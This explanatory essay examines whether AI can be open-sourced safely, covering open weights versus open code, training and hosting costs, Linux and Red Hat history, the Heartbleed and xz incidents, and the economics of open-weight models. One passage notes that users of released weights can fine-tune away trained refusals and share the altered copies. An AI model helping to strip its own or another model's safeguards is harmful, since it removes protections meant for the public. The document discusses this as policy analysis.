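# Open-source licensing and artificial general intelligence: can the code be opened without enabling dangerous uses?

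## Code, weights and capability: what can be opened

Open-source AI is AI whose makers publish some or all of what others need to run, study and change it. The practice comes from ordinary software, where programmers have for decades shared source code, the human-readable text of a program, under standard licences. In AI, the word "open" covers a wider range of releases. A developer may publish only the programs that train a model, only the finished model, or everything including the training data. These releases give outsiders very different things, and the difference matters more as systems grow more capable.

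The far end of that growth is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed ranking general systems against skilled adults: a system is "competent" if it reaches at least the median, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) favours opening even AGI, but calls the present debate about its risks and benefits highly speculative. The exact definition does not settle whether to release a system, because a system can be dangerous in one field, such as breaking into computers, long before it meets any of these definitions.

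### The parts of an AI system

To build a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, engineers write training code and run it on many specialised chips at once. They feed it a very large amount of text, cut into tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. The model predicts the next token, and the code compares the prediction with the real text, then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the next prediction slightly more accurate.

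Eiras and colleagues divide model development into stages. Pre-training on trillions of tokens, mostly from the internet, gives the model grammar and broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune it under supervision on a much smaller and better set of examples. In the alignment stage, they use people's preferences among the model's answers to make it follow instructions. After training, inference code loads the weights and turns a question into an answer.

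Someone who obtains only the training code has to train a model before using one. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian-first language models built by following the pipeline of nanochat, a small, free, open-source package for training chatbots. Training the largest model, with 5.9 billion parameters, still took 131 billion tokens and about 30.7 days of continuous running.

With the training data, an outsider can check what text a model learned from and, given code and chips, repeat the training. The data is much larger than the weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pre-training text of Olmo 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, at 5.93 trillion tokens, or 23.7 terabytes. The weights of a model that size, at two bytes per parameter, take up 14 gigabytes, about 1/1,700 as much.

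The weights are the valuable part. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe them as the numbers that capture what a model has learned through a very resource-intensive process. Anyone who has the weights can skip that process. The code that runs a model is useless without them, but it is easy to get, since free programs such as vLLM and SGLang load most published models. Computing power is the only one of the three that cannot be copied, so each user has to buy or rent it.

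### What an open-source licence grants

Copyright law by default forbids strangers to copy or change a program. An open-source licence lifts that ban in advance for everyone: anyone may use, study, change and share the program, for any purpose, without asking. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 ask little in return, chiefly that copies keep the copyright notice, so a company may fold the code into a closed product and sell it. Copyleft licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, add a duty. Whoever distributes a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. The duty begins only with distribution; a company that changes GPL code and runs it on its own servers owes nobody the result. (A variant, the AGPL, closes that gap.)

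Both kinds of licence set terms for sharing a program but don't limit what people do with it. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, the accepted test of whether a licence is open source, forbids such limits. Under rule 6, "No Discrimination Against Fields of Endeavor", a licence "must not restrict anyone from making use of the program in a specific field", such as business or genetic research. Rule 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, on the reasoning that open source gains most when the widest range of people can contribute. Under the commentary on rule 5, a licence may warn users about export control laws but may not include those restrictions in its own terms.

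A licence that forbids use in weapons therefore does not meet the definition of open source, even if the ban is sensible. An author who wants to prevent dangerous uses of a program and still call it open source can do so only by choosing what to publish.

### Open code and open capability

*Open code* means that the programs that build or run a system are public under an open licence. *Open capability* means that anyone can use everything the system can do, without asking permission and at a cost they can afford. In ordinary software the two are nearly the same, because someone who downloads the source of a text editor can build the whole tool on a laptop in minutes. An AI system's code can be open without its capability being open, because most of the ability is in the weights, and producing weights takes data and computing power that do not come with the code.

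The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights and code of its V4 models under the MIT licence (DeepSeek, 2026). People who use V4 through the company's servers instead accept its terms of service. The model card describes the training data only in general terms, as public internet text and datasets licensed from third parties. The published code is mainly for running the model, so V4 counts as open code for that purpose but closed for training.

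A fully open model gives outsiders more to work with. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, publishes the weights, training code and data of its OLMo 2 models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers used OLMo 2's architecture, its training infrastructure and 50 billion tokens from its data mix to train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch. They then trained a version with extra data and another with 4 billion parameters. Nobody outside DeepSeek can retrain V4 from scratch in this way.

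The table sorts the cases by training code, since that is where these releases differ most.

| | Capability not open | Capability open |
|---|---|---|
| **Training code public** | Training code without weights or computers: nanochat, for someone with no chips to run it on | Fully open model: OLMo 2, with weights, code and data |
| **Training code withheld** | Hosted access only: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on the company's terms | Weights without the full training code: DeepSeek V4 |

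Hosted access is often the cheapest way to use a strong model, but it is in the left column because users depend on the host's permission. The host can monitor, limit or close their accounts. The options in the right-hand column have no such host. Withholding the data and training code does little to hinder someone with harmful aims, because the weights already provide the model's capability. It mainly hinders scientists and auditors. The potential for harm also depends on what the model can do. A fully open model with 1 billion parameters gives users all of its capability, but that capability is small by current standards.

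### What training costs, and what a copy costs

Whether people can afford to work with an open model depends partly on its size. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a large open-weight model that Z.ai, the Chinese company also trading as Zhipu AI, released in February 2026. The model has 744 billion parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that its weights are divided into many blocks and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model uses about 40 billion parameters per token.

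The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI, gives a rule of thumb for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. On the way forward each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs about twice as much. The Commission states the rule for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. For a mixture of experts the active count is the right one to use:

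C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 744 billion of GLM-5's parameters, rather than only the active ones, would overstate its training compute almost nineteenfold. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for the larger of its two V4 models. The same calculation for that model gives at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, so GLM-5 is no outlier. The largest Neurograf model needed about 4.7 × 10²¹. Training GLM-5 on the Neurograf team's machines at the same speed would take more than 120 years.

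Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the number of operations one chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. They use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which fits both Nvidia's H100 chip and its export version, and assume that pre-training reaches between 15% and 35% of that peak. At 25%, GLM-5 needs about 7.7 million chip-hours. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate the training run would cost about $21 million, and at the advertised median of $3.53 it would cost $27 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for efficiency and rent give estimates from $8 million to $38 million.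 These figures exclude the reinforcement learning that came after the base model, and they assume H100 prices, whatever chips Z.ai used.

Running a copy poses a different problem, which is fitting the model into memory:

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter

All 744 billion parameters must be held in memory, since any block of them may be needed for the next token. They take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each, or nearly 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each.

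Reports disagree on the size of the GLM models. The *GLM 5.3* record on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights, lists 753.3 billion parameters for a later model in the family. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, 753 billion is a count of the numbers in the published files, while 744 billion is the company's headline figure for GLM-5. The difference is about 1%, too small to matter here. The same record can be used to check the formula. Nearly all of GLM-5.3's parameters take one byte each and about 2.1 billion take two, which predicts 755.4 gigabytes, close to the 755.7 gigabytes stored on Hugging Face.

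An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold GLM-5 at one byte per parameter, with room left for the text being processed. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the H200 at $3.62 an hour on one rental market, so eight cost about $29 an hour, or $700 a day. The price of the training run would rent that server for 83 years, but someone who downloads the model can rent the server for only the hours they need.

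Changing the model is also cheap by the same arithmetic. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, a generous amount for teaching a narrow skill, takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the same efficiency, that is about 27 H100-hours and costs about $75. The actual cost is higher because full fine-tuning keeps several extra numbers in memory for every parameter and small jobs use chips inefficiently.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise, and that misuse would therefore come from well-resourced actors. The point about expertise is sound, but the cost calculations above are less reassuring, and users keep compressing the files. At half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, GLM-5 would need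 372 gigabytes, which fits on three H200s for about $11 an hour. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology firm noze, reports that by 2 September several such four-bit versions were in circulation and one set of compressed copies had 74,544 downloads. Cheaper chips contributed little to the lower cost of running these models, since rents for several Nvidia chips rose that autumn. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the rent for the newer B200 rose 4.7% in one week of November, to $9.52 an hour.

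The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12.3% of the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research computing over the year to mid-2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If that share held for GLM-5, its $21 million final run was part of about $170 million of computing. A person who downloads the weights avoids all of this spending. A rival laboratory that gets only the code and a frank technical report can also avoid a good part of it, because it need not repeat the failed experiments. Denain and Wu raise this possibility but find the evidence inconclusive. A company that copies from the leaders should spend a larger share on final runs, but of the two followers they studied, one did and Z.ai did not. Still, publishing the code while withholding the weights protects much better against a lone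 attacker than against a state or a rich company, which can afford $20 million and may be shorter of know-how than of money.

### Why release runs one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk, and Özcan and colleagues describe open release as having "no undo button". Weights are files, so downloaded copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original or withdraws the download page. noze counted 94,403 downloads of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by 2 September, and the Hugging Face record later showed 442,064.

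Published source code is just as hard to recall, but a developer that releases weights also gives up controls it would have kept as a host. Tse and colleagues list these controls. The developer can no longer see who uses the model, trace misuse to its source, or make anyone install a corrected version. Users can run the model without the labels that mark text or images as machine-made. They can also fine-tune away trained refusals and similar safeguards, then pass the altered copy to many people who lack the skill to make it themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

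Developers who wait can still choose later whether to release a model's weights, but waiting has drawbacks. Researchers who need the weights lose time, and defenders who would run the model on their own machines depend on a few hosts in the meantime. Eiras and colleagues judge that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, both for present systems and for AGI. The fact that a release can't be undone doesn't refute that judgment, but it does raise the standard of proof before a release, because a mistaken release lasts as long as the copies do, while a mistaken delay sets work back by months. The harm a published model adds may fade as other tools match its capabilities, but its publisher can't control how fast that happens.

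### Openness by degrees

A model can be partly open in many ways. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". It separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. Even the most open laboratories of the day, Bostrom observes, could have gone further, for instance by putting always-on webcams and microphones in their offices. He finds openness about safety methods and goals plausibly good in both the short and the long run, but is warier of open code and open science, which could intensify competition between developers. A developer can therefore be open in some respects and closed in others without contradiction, for example by publishing its safety tests and training code but keeping the weights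 on its own servers.

Bostrom also explains that a company can profit from giving software away if it owns something the software makes more valuable. His example is a software firm that sells consulting and technical support. The release of GLM-5 is harder to explain this way, because the model costs tens of millions of dollars to make and any competitor with a rack of chips can sell access to it.

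The cases that follow bear on two questions, one about danger and one about money. The first is how much of a highly capable system its makers can publish before outsiders have the capability itself, and whether licences, laws or training choices can prevent the worst uses. The second is who pays to train the next model when anyone can copy the last one for free.

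## Linux and the internet: open code that made money

Linux is a kernel, the part of an operating system that shares out a computer's processor, memory and devices among other programs. Linus Torvalds, a student at the University of Helsinki, announced it as a hobby in August 1991. The first version, released that September, had about 10,000 lines of code, and its licence forbade anyone to charge for copies. Early in 1992 Torvalds moved it to the GPL, the copyleft licence that Richard Stallman had written for GNU, a project to build a free operating system. By then GNU had a compiler and most of the other tools it needed, but Linux gave it the working kernel it lacked.

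The change of licence let anyone sell Linux, on a disk or inside a machine. Companies could also contribute fairly safely, because copyleft barred competitors from selling an improved version with secret source code. In late 2000, IBM promised to spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. The kernel now runs on Android phones, most cloud servers and all 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list.

Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* reports that 389 developers contributed to version 2.6.11 of the Linux kernel and 1,150 to version 2.6.30, about four years later. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that version 7.3, released in October 2026, had 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors.

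### Who pays for the kernel

Most of these people do the work for an employer. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, traced the 14,251 changes in the April 2026 release to 2,362 developers and 225 known employers. Intel's staff wrote 10.8% of the changes, Google's 7.5%, AMD's 6.6%, Red Hat's 6.5% and Qualcomm's 5.6%. Developers with no employer wrote 4.2%, and Corbet could not find the employer, if any, behind another 11.7%. Even if everyone in that last group were a volunteer, paid staff and consultants would account for about 84% of the changes. Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Survey Confirms Professionalism of Linux Kernel* reported that companies already funded most developers' work in the years up to version 2.6.24.

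The companies have different reasons to pay. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm sell chips, and few people will buy a server chip that Linux can't run on. Vaughan-Nichols reports that about a third of the initial patch for version 7.3 was definitions for AMD's graphics hardware and related code. Google and Meta run their data centres on Linux and want it to suit their needs. In Corbet's *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026), Meta's staff wrote 2.6% of the changes but accounted for 11.8% of the sign-offs that maintainers add when they accept other people's work, more than any other company.

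Newcomers often don't stay. Corbet followed 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and 2022, and 36% of them contributed to only one release. Just under a fifth were still contributing in 2025. A project can survive that turnover if it has a core of people who are paid to work on it.

### Protocols and the Apache server

The internet's success rests on open specifications as much as on open programs. Computers on the internet exchange data using two main protocols, or sets of rules. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts an address on each packet of data so that machines along the way can pass it on. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) numbers the packets, resends lost ones and puts them back in order. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design in 1974, and the US Defense Department, which funded the work, switched its ARPANET network to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Anyone could read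 the specifications and implement them without paying a fee. The University of California, Berkeley, wrote a working version with government money and later released it under a permissive licence, which let companies use it in closed products.

Taxpayers had already paid for TCP/IP, so nobody had to sell it to recover the cost. Private firms made their money from products and services used with it. Cisco sold routers, telephone companies sold connections, and later Amazon and Google sold services to the people connected. CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the basic software of the World Wide Web in the public domain in April 1993. That same spring the University of Minnesota announced licence fees for some users of its Gopher server, then a popular rival to the web, and Gopher faded over the next few years. The fee gave businesses a good reason to build on the web instead, but it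 wasn't the only cause of Gopher's decline, since the web also offered links inside the text and soon pictures.

The Apache web server, a program that sends pages to browsers on request, was developed by its own users. In 1995, work on a server from the University of Illinois had stalled, so a group of webmasters who relied on it pooled their patches. Within about a year, theirs was the most popular web server. Its licence was permissive, and in 1998 IBM dropped its own server and built its commercial WebSphere product around Apache. IBM needed a web server to sell other products, and sharing the cost of developing one was cheaper than paying for it alone. Eiras and colleagues cite a 2021 figure that more than 60% of websites ran on open-source servers such as Apache and Nginx. Nginx, a later and faster competitor, had its own company, which F5 Networks bought in 2019 for $670 million.

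### Earning from code that anyone can copy

Economists call two products complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheaper printers do for ink. A firm that gives code away cuts the price of one complement to zero and charges for another. Usually, the firm publishes a program, and other people adopt it because it is free and they can inspect it. Some of them come to depend on it and need something the download doesn't include, which the firm can sell.

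Support is the simplest thing to sell. A bank that runs its payments on free software wants someone to answer the phone, fix faults and promise security updates for ten years. Hosting goes further, because the customer pays the company to run the program instead of installing it. Hardware makers earn their money from hardware, so Intel gains from a better Linux whether or not anyone pays for Linux. In a similar example from Bostrom, a mining company can profit from a new extraction technique that its rivals are free to copy, because it owns ore that the technique makes accessible.

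Open code can also save a company money, even if it brings in no revenue. *What to share, when, and where* (2022) describes a company that faced a high price for proprietary infrastructure software, so it wrote a replacement and published it, partly to gain bargaining power with the supplier. The company also hoped that outsiders would eventually take over running the software and free its own team for other work. Sharing code can reduce maintenance too. A firm that changes an open program and keeps the change private has to fit it again to every new version. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which organisations kept 86 such private versions on average, each needing about 60 hours of work per release. The total is about 5,160 hours per release, or nearly three years of one person's time. Sending the changes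 back to the project passes most of that work to the project's maintainers.

The survey, with 567 usable responses, estimated the return on contributing at 2.5 times the cost. This figure warrants some caution because the Linux Foundation depends on corporate membership fees and the respondents estimated their own benefits. The average also seems low given the returns for each type of contribution, which are 3.6 for code, 3.2 for community work, 2.4 for money and 4.8 for foundation contributions. If the 2.5 figure is an average of these four, money gifts must make up almost nine-tenths of the total.

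Openness also helps with hiring, though this benefit is harder to measure. Programmers publish good work partly to show future employers what they can do. Bostrom thinks this motive is especially strong among the most capable young AI researchers, which gives a laboratory that wants to hire them a selfish reason to let them publish. He adds that doing open research keeps a firm's staff able to follow what others discover, and that copying an idea takes time, so the originator has a head start even without a patent. But he acknowledges that research spending might fall if firms could no longer gain anything from exclusivity.

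### Red Hat

Red Hat, founded in 1993, began by selling Linux on disks. That became a poor business once people could download the same software, and in the early 2000s the company turned to selling subscriptions to Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Subscribers get a tested combination of the kernel and thousands of other programs, certification that it works with particular hardware and commercial software, years of security fixes, and technical support. The code stays open. In the financial year that ended in February 2019, Red Hat took in about $3.4 billion, most of it from subscriptions, and in July 2019 IBM bought the company for $34 billion.

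The price makes sense only because Red Hat did not have to write the software it sold. Its staff made 6.5% of the changes in version 7.0 of the kernel, and its customers got all of them. The same openness lets others undercut it. From 2004 a volunteer project called CentOS rebuilt Red Hat's system from the published source and gave it away, and Oracle has sold support for its own rebuild since 2006. Red Hat took over CentOS in 2014, announced the end of the free copy in 2020, and in 2023 stopped publishing the exact source of its enterprise system to the general public. Customers can still get the source, which is all the GPL requires, but Red Hat's contract lets it drop a subscriber who passes it on. Even the best-known success of open source has come to protect its income partly by restricting access to its code.

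AI could now erode the business of supporting free code, which copying never harmed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that customers still need someone to choose free code, adapt it, check it and keep it working. Red Hat sells those services. If AI agents do the same work cheaply, free code becomes more useful and support for it becomes harder to sell.

### What the free code is worth

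Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School tried to put a price on all this in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). They took the packages that companies most often use and estimated the cost of writing each one again. For this they used COCOMO II, a standard model that predicts programmers' effort from the length of a program. In its ordinary setting the formula is roughly:

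person-months ≈ 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.1

A program of 100,000 lines comes out at about 466 person-months, or 39 years of one programmer's work, and multiplying by wages gives a cost. The study then makes two sums, where C is the cost of rewriting a package and N the number of firms that use it:

supply-side value = sum of C over all packages

demand-side value = sum of C × N over all packages

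The supply-side value, $4.15 billion, is what society would pay to rewrite all the code once. The demand-side value, $8.8 trillion, is what companies would pay if each had to write its own version of every package it uses. Wladawsky-Berger gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for this second figure. Dividing $8.8 trillion by $4.15 billion shows that the average dollar of code is counted about 2,100 times. Since companies spent an estimated $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, the study concludes that they would have spent 3.5 times as much without open source.

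Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that if free databases vanished, a few vendors would write one and sell it, rather than thousands of companies each writing their own. In an appendix, the study Whitacre criticizes estimates the extra spending in that case at only $177 million, which would be too small to notice. Whitacre is right about what companies would do, and the $8.8 trillion is best read as a ceiling that nobody would pay. But $177 million seems too low. It is about a twenty-third of the cost of writing the code once, so a vendor would need decades of such revenue to break even, and sellers of a product that every company needs usually charge much more than that.

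The method has other weaknesses. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) notes that counting lines of code leaves out maintenance and non-technical work, which may be most of the effort for old and widely used programs. The breakdown by language is also strange. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, programs in Go have a demand-side value of more than $5 trillion, over four times that of JavaScript in second place, while Python, the second most popular language on GitHub, has a supply-side value of just $55 million.

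Open-source software has millions of users, but a small group of developers produced most of its value, whichever of these prices is used. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) finds that about 5% of developers, or about 3,000 people, produced 93% of the supply-side value and 96% of the demand-side value.

### When cloud companies sold the code

A firm that gives its code away can make money from support and hosting only if customers buy them from that firm. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had the servers, customers and billing systems to offer someone else's free database as a service, and when they did, the company that wrote it could end up competing with its own program. Four of the best-known companies in this position changed their licences.

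| Program | Old licence | New terms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | AGPL | Server Side Public License (SSPL), October 2018 | Amazon launched a compatible database in January 2019; MongoDB kept the SSPL |
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | Apache 2.0 | SSPL or Elastic's own licence, January 2021 | Amazon continued the old version as OpenSearch; Elastic added the AGPL as an option in August 2024 |
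| HashiCorp's Terraform, which sets up cloud servers | Mozilla Public License | Business Source License, August 2023 | Competitors continued the old version as OpenTofu; IBM completed its $6.4 billion purchase of HashiCorp in February 2025 |
| Redis, a fast in-memory database | BSD (permissive) | SSPL or Redis's own licence, March 2024 | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others backed a continuation called Valkey; Redis added the AGPL in May 2025 |

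The SSPL lets anyone run the program, but a company that offers it to others as a service must publish the code of the whole service, including its backup, monitoring and management software. No large cloud company will do that, so in practice the clause bans them from selling the program as a service. The Open Source Initiative refuses to count the SSPL as open source because the license discriminates against one field of endeavour. HashiCorp's Business Source License restricts competitors more directly. Anyone can read the source and most people may use it freely, but not to compete with HashiCorp, and each version becomes open source after four years. HashiCorp aimed the license mainly at smaller firms selling services around Terraform rather than at the cloud giants.

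None of these companies could withdraw the open licence from versions they had already released, so others could legally continue developing the last open version as a separate project, or fork. OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey all began this way. Elastic and Redis later returned to an open licence, but they chose the AGPL, which requires a host to publish its changes to the program, rather than the permissive terms they had left. By then the forks had their own maintainers and users.

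The retreats did not clearly fail. MongoDB's yearly revenue rose from $267 million to about $2 billion in the six years after its licence change, though much of the growth came from its own hosting service, launched before the change. HashiCorp found a buyer. MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp could change their licences because outside contributors had signed agreements giving the company wide rights over their code. Redis had no such agreements, but the permissive BSD terms let the company put later versions under a new licence. Changing Linux's copyleft licence would require all of its thousands of copyright holders to agree, and the companies that pay for Linux never expected to sell the kernel itself.

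### Many eyes

Eric Raymond wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a late-1990s essay on how Linux programmers work, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if anyone can read the code, someone will see each mistake and someone will know how to fix it. Two famous failures test this claim.

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic for a large part of the web. In March 2012 it gained a feature called a heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender states the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that it was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or the server's private key. The flaw was in public code for two years before researchers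 at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently and disclosed it in April 2014 as Heartbleed. Anyone could have read the code, but nearly everyone assumed that others had done so. Many companies depended on OpenSSL, yet it had only one full-time developer and about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies pledged money only after the flaw was disclosed.

An attacker used the openness of xz, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, to plant a backdoor. Lasse Collin maintained the tools in his spare time, without pay. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful patches, while other accounts, probably run by the same person or group, complained that Collin was too slow and should hand over some control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands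 on affected servers. The attacker hid the harmful code in test files and put a script that activated it only in the release package, not in the public repository where reviewers would look. In March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published the finding before the backdoor reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems.

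Freund could trace the fault because the code was open, but he started looking because a login was slow, and nobody had caught the backdoor by reading the code. After these two cases, Raymond's claim still holds for code that people actually read, but making code public doesn't ensure that anyone reads it.

Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the number of catalogued security flaws fixed per kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500 by version 7.2, mainly because people now use AI tools to read the source. Many of the findings are trivial or wrong, and the kernel's maintainers catalogue almost any fix that might affect security, so the count overstates the danger. But some of the flaws are real and had been in the code all along. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the two-week merge window for that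 version brought in 19,671 commits, up from the usual 15,000 or so, and that Torvalds credits AI tools with much of the growth.

The shortage is now of people to check and merge fixes. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, called the team "completely overwhelmed", and Lorenzo Stoakes, a maintainer at Arm, has given up some of the reviewing. But in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), Torvalds relays a report that fixes in one area of the kernel now arrive faster than new bug reports, though he doubts that most other areas have reached that point. Closed code evidently has many flaws too, since the same article reports that Microsoft fixed 974 in September and Oracle fixed 1,449 in a single month.

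### What carries over to AI

Eiras and colleagues argue that generative AI could repeat the success of open-source software if developers follow sound principles, and an industry letter of July 2026 appeals to the same history. The comparison partly holds, because the programs that train and run models are ordinary software, and companies share them for the same reasons they share other software. A chip maker gains if free inference code runs well on its chips, and a cloud company gains if customers have more models to run. People can also use AI tools to look for flaws in this code, as they do with the Linux kernel.

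Model weights differ from Linux first in the cost of the initial copy. Torvalds wrote the first Linux in a few months on a home computer. It was useful to a few people almost at once, and each of them could add a driver or repair a fault. GLM-5 took an estimated $21 million of computing for its final training run, or $170 million including the research behind it. One company had to pay for that before anybody got a useful model, whereas hundreds of employers shared the cost of Linux. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's figures imply that rewriting all the widely used open-source packages in the world would cost about 24 times the $170 million. Bostrom's head start is also shorter for weights, because a rival can host them on the day of release but needs time to understand and reimplement an idea. Model developers therefore face the same competition as Elastic and Redis, with more money to recover,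 and their accounts would have to show whether any of them recovers it.

Outside contribution does not carry over well to AI models either. A patch to the kernel may be ten readable lines, which a maintainer can check and merge with thousands of others. A change in a model's behaviour can be spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, and two teams' fine-tuned versions don't simply combine into a model with both improvements. Outsiders can do valuable work by testing a model, adapting it and improving the code around it, but the next, stronger model usually comes from another large training run. This also weakens the protection that forks gave users. When Redis changed its licence, Valkey's backers could continue from the last open version with a modest team of programmers. If a developer stops publishing weights, users keep the old model but may need tens of millions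 of dollars to make its successor.

A repair also has to reach users. In Linux, a fix passes from its author to a maintainer, into a stable release, through a distributor such as Red Hat, and finally to a machine whose owner has to install it. The process is unreliable. Two months after Heartbleed was disclosed, about 300,000 servers were still vulnerable, according to a post by the security researcher Robert Graham cited in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*. In 2026, a kernel user complained that incomplete fixes and sudden disclosures had forced several new releases within days, Brown recounts in *Zack's Kernel News*. But most owners of vulnerable servers want the fix, because the flaw exposes them to attack, and those who don't install it are mostly busy or careless.

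A published model that helps its user break into other people's computers puts those people at risk. Its developer cannot force an update, and people who want the harmful help have the most reason to keep the old copy. Defenders can still repair the software that attackers would target, but they depend on the same overloaded maintainers and on server owners who may take months to install a fix.

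## DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and Meta: can giving away weights pay?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence. Liang Wenfeng had founded the laboratory in Hangzhou and funded it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens, against $60 for o1. Within a week its app led Apple's US download chart. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

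Investors feared that good models would no longer need so many chips. Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, the base model for R1. That figure excluded staff, failed experiments and the price of the chips. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer.

The release of R1 shook the stock market and made DeepSeek famous, but it brought in little money. The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* puts revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million. If that was ten times the figure for all of 2025, DeepSeek's revenue in the year it released R1 was about $7 million.

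### The same model from another host

A developer that publishes weights can still sell hosted access to the model. Let p be the price of a million tokens, c the cost of producing them, Q the number of millions sold, and R what the developer spent on research and training. The developer covers its costs only if

(p − c) × Q ≥ R

Another company that downloads the weights has no R to recover, so it makes money at any price above c. If both companies have the same running costs, the second can always charge less than the developer needs to. Competition then pushes p towards c, and the developer never recovers its research costs.

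Prices for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, illustrate the problem. In autumn 2025 customers could buy the September version from Moonshot or from other hosts, including DeepInfra, which competes on price, and Groq, which runs models at high speed on chips it designed. The last column shows the price of a job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

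| Host | Million input tokens | Million output tokens | The job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (developer) | $0.60 | $2.50 | $1.10 |
| DeepInfra | $0.50 | $2.00 | $0.90 |
| Groq | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.60 |

Moonshot trained the model, but other companies also sold access to it. DeepInfra charged 18% less than Moonshot. Groq charged 45% more and still found customers, because some buyers will pay for speed.

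Developers do have some protection, because the cost c differs between hosts and a large developer may have the lowest. A host of a mixture-of-experts model needs a great many simultaneous users to keep all its chips busy, and DeepSeek had them. In early 2025 it reported that, in one day, chips that would have cost $87,072 to rent produced tokens worth $562,027 at R1's full price. Actual income was much lower, since the app was free and DeepSeek gave discounts. But the low cost helps explain why two American hosts, Together AI and Fireworks, first charged $7 and $8 for a million R1 tokens and could not come near DeepSeek's price.

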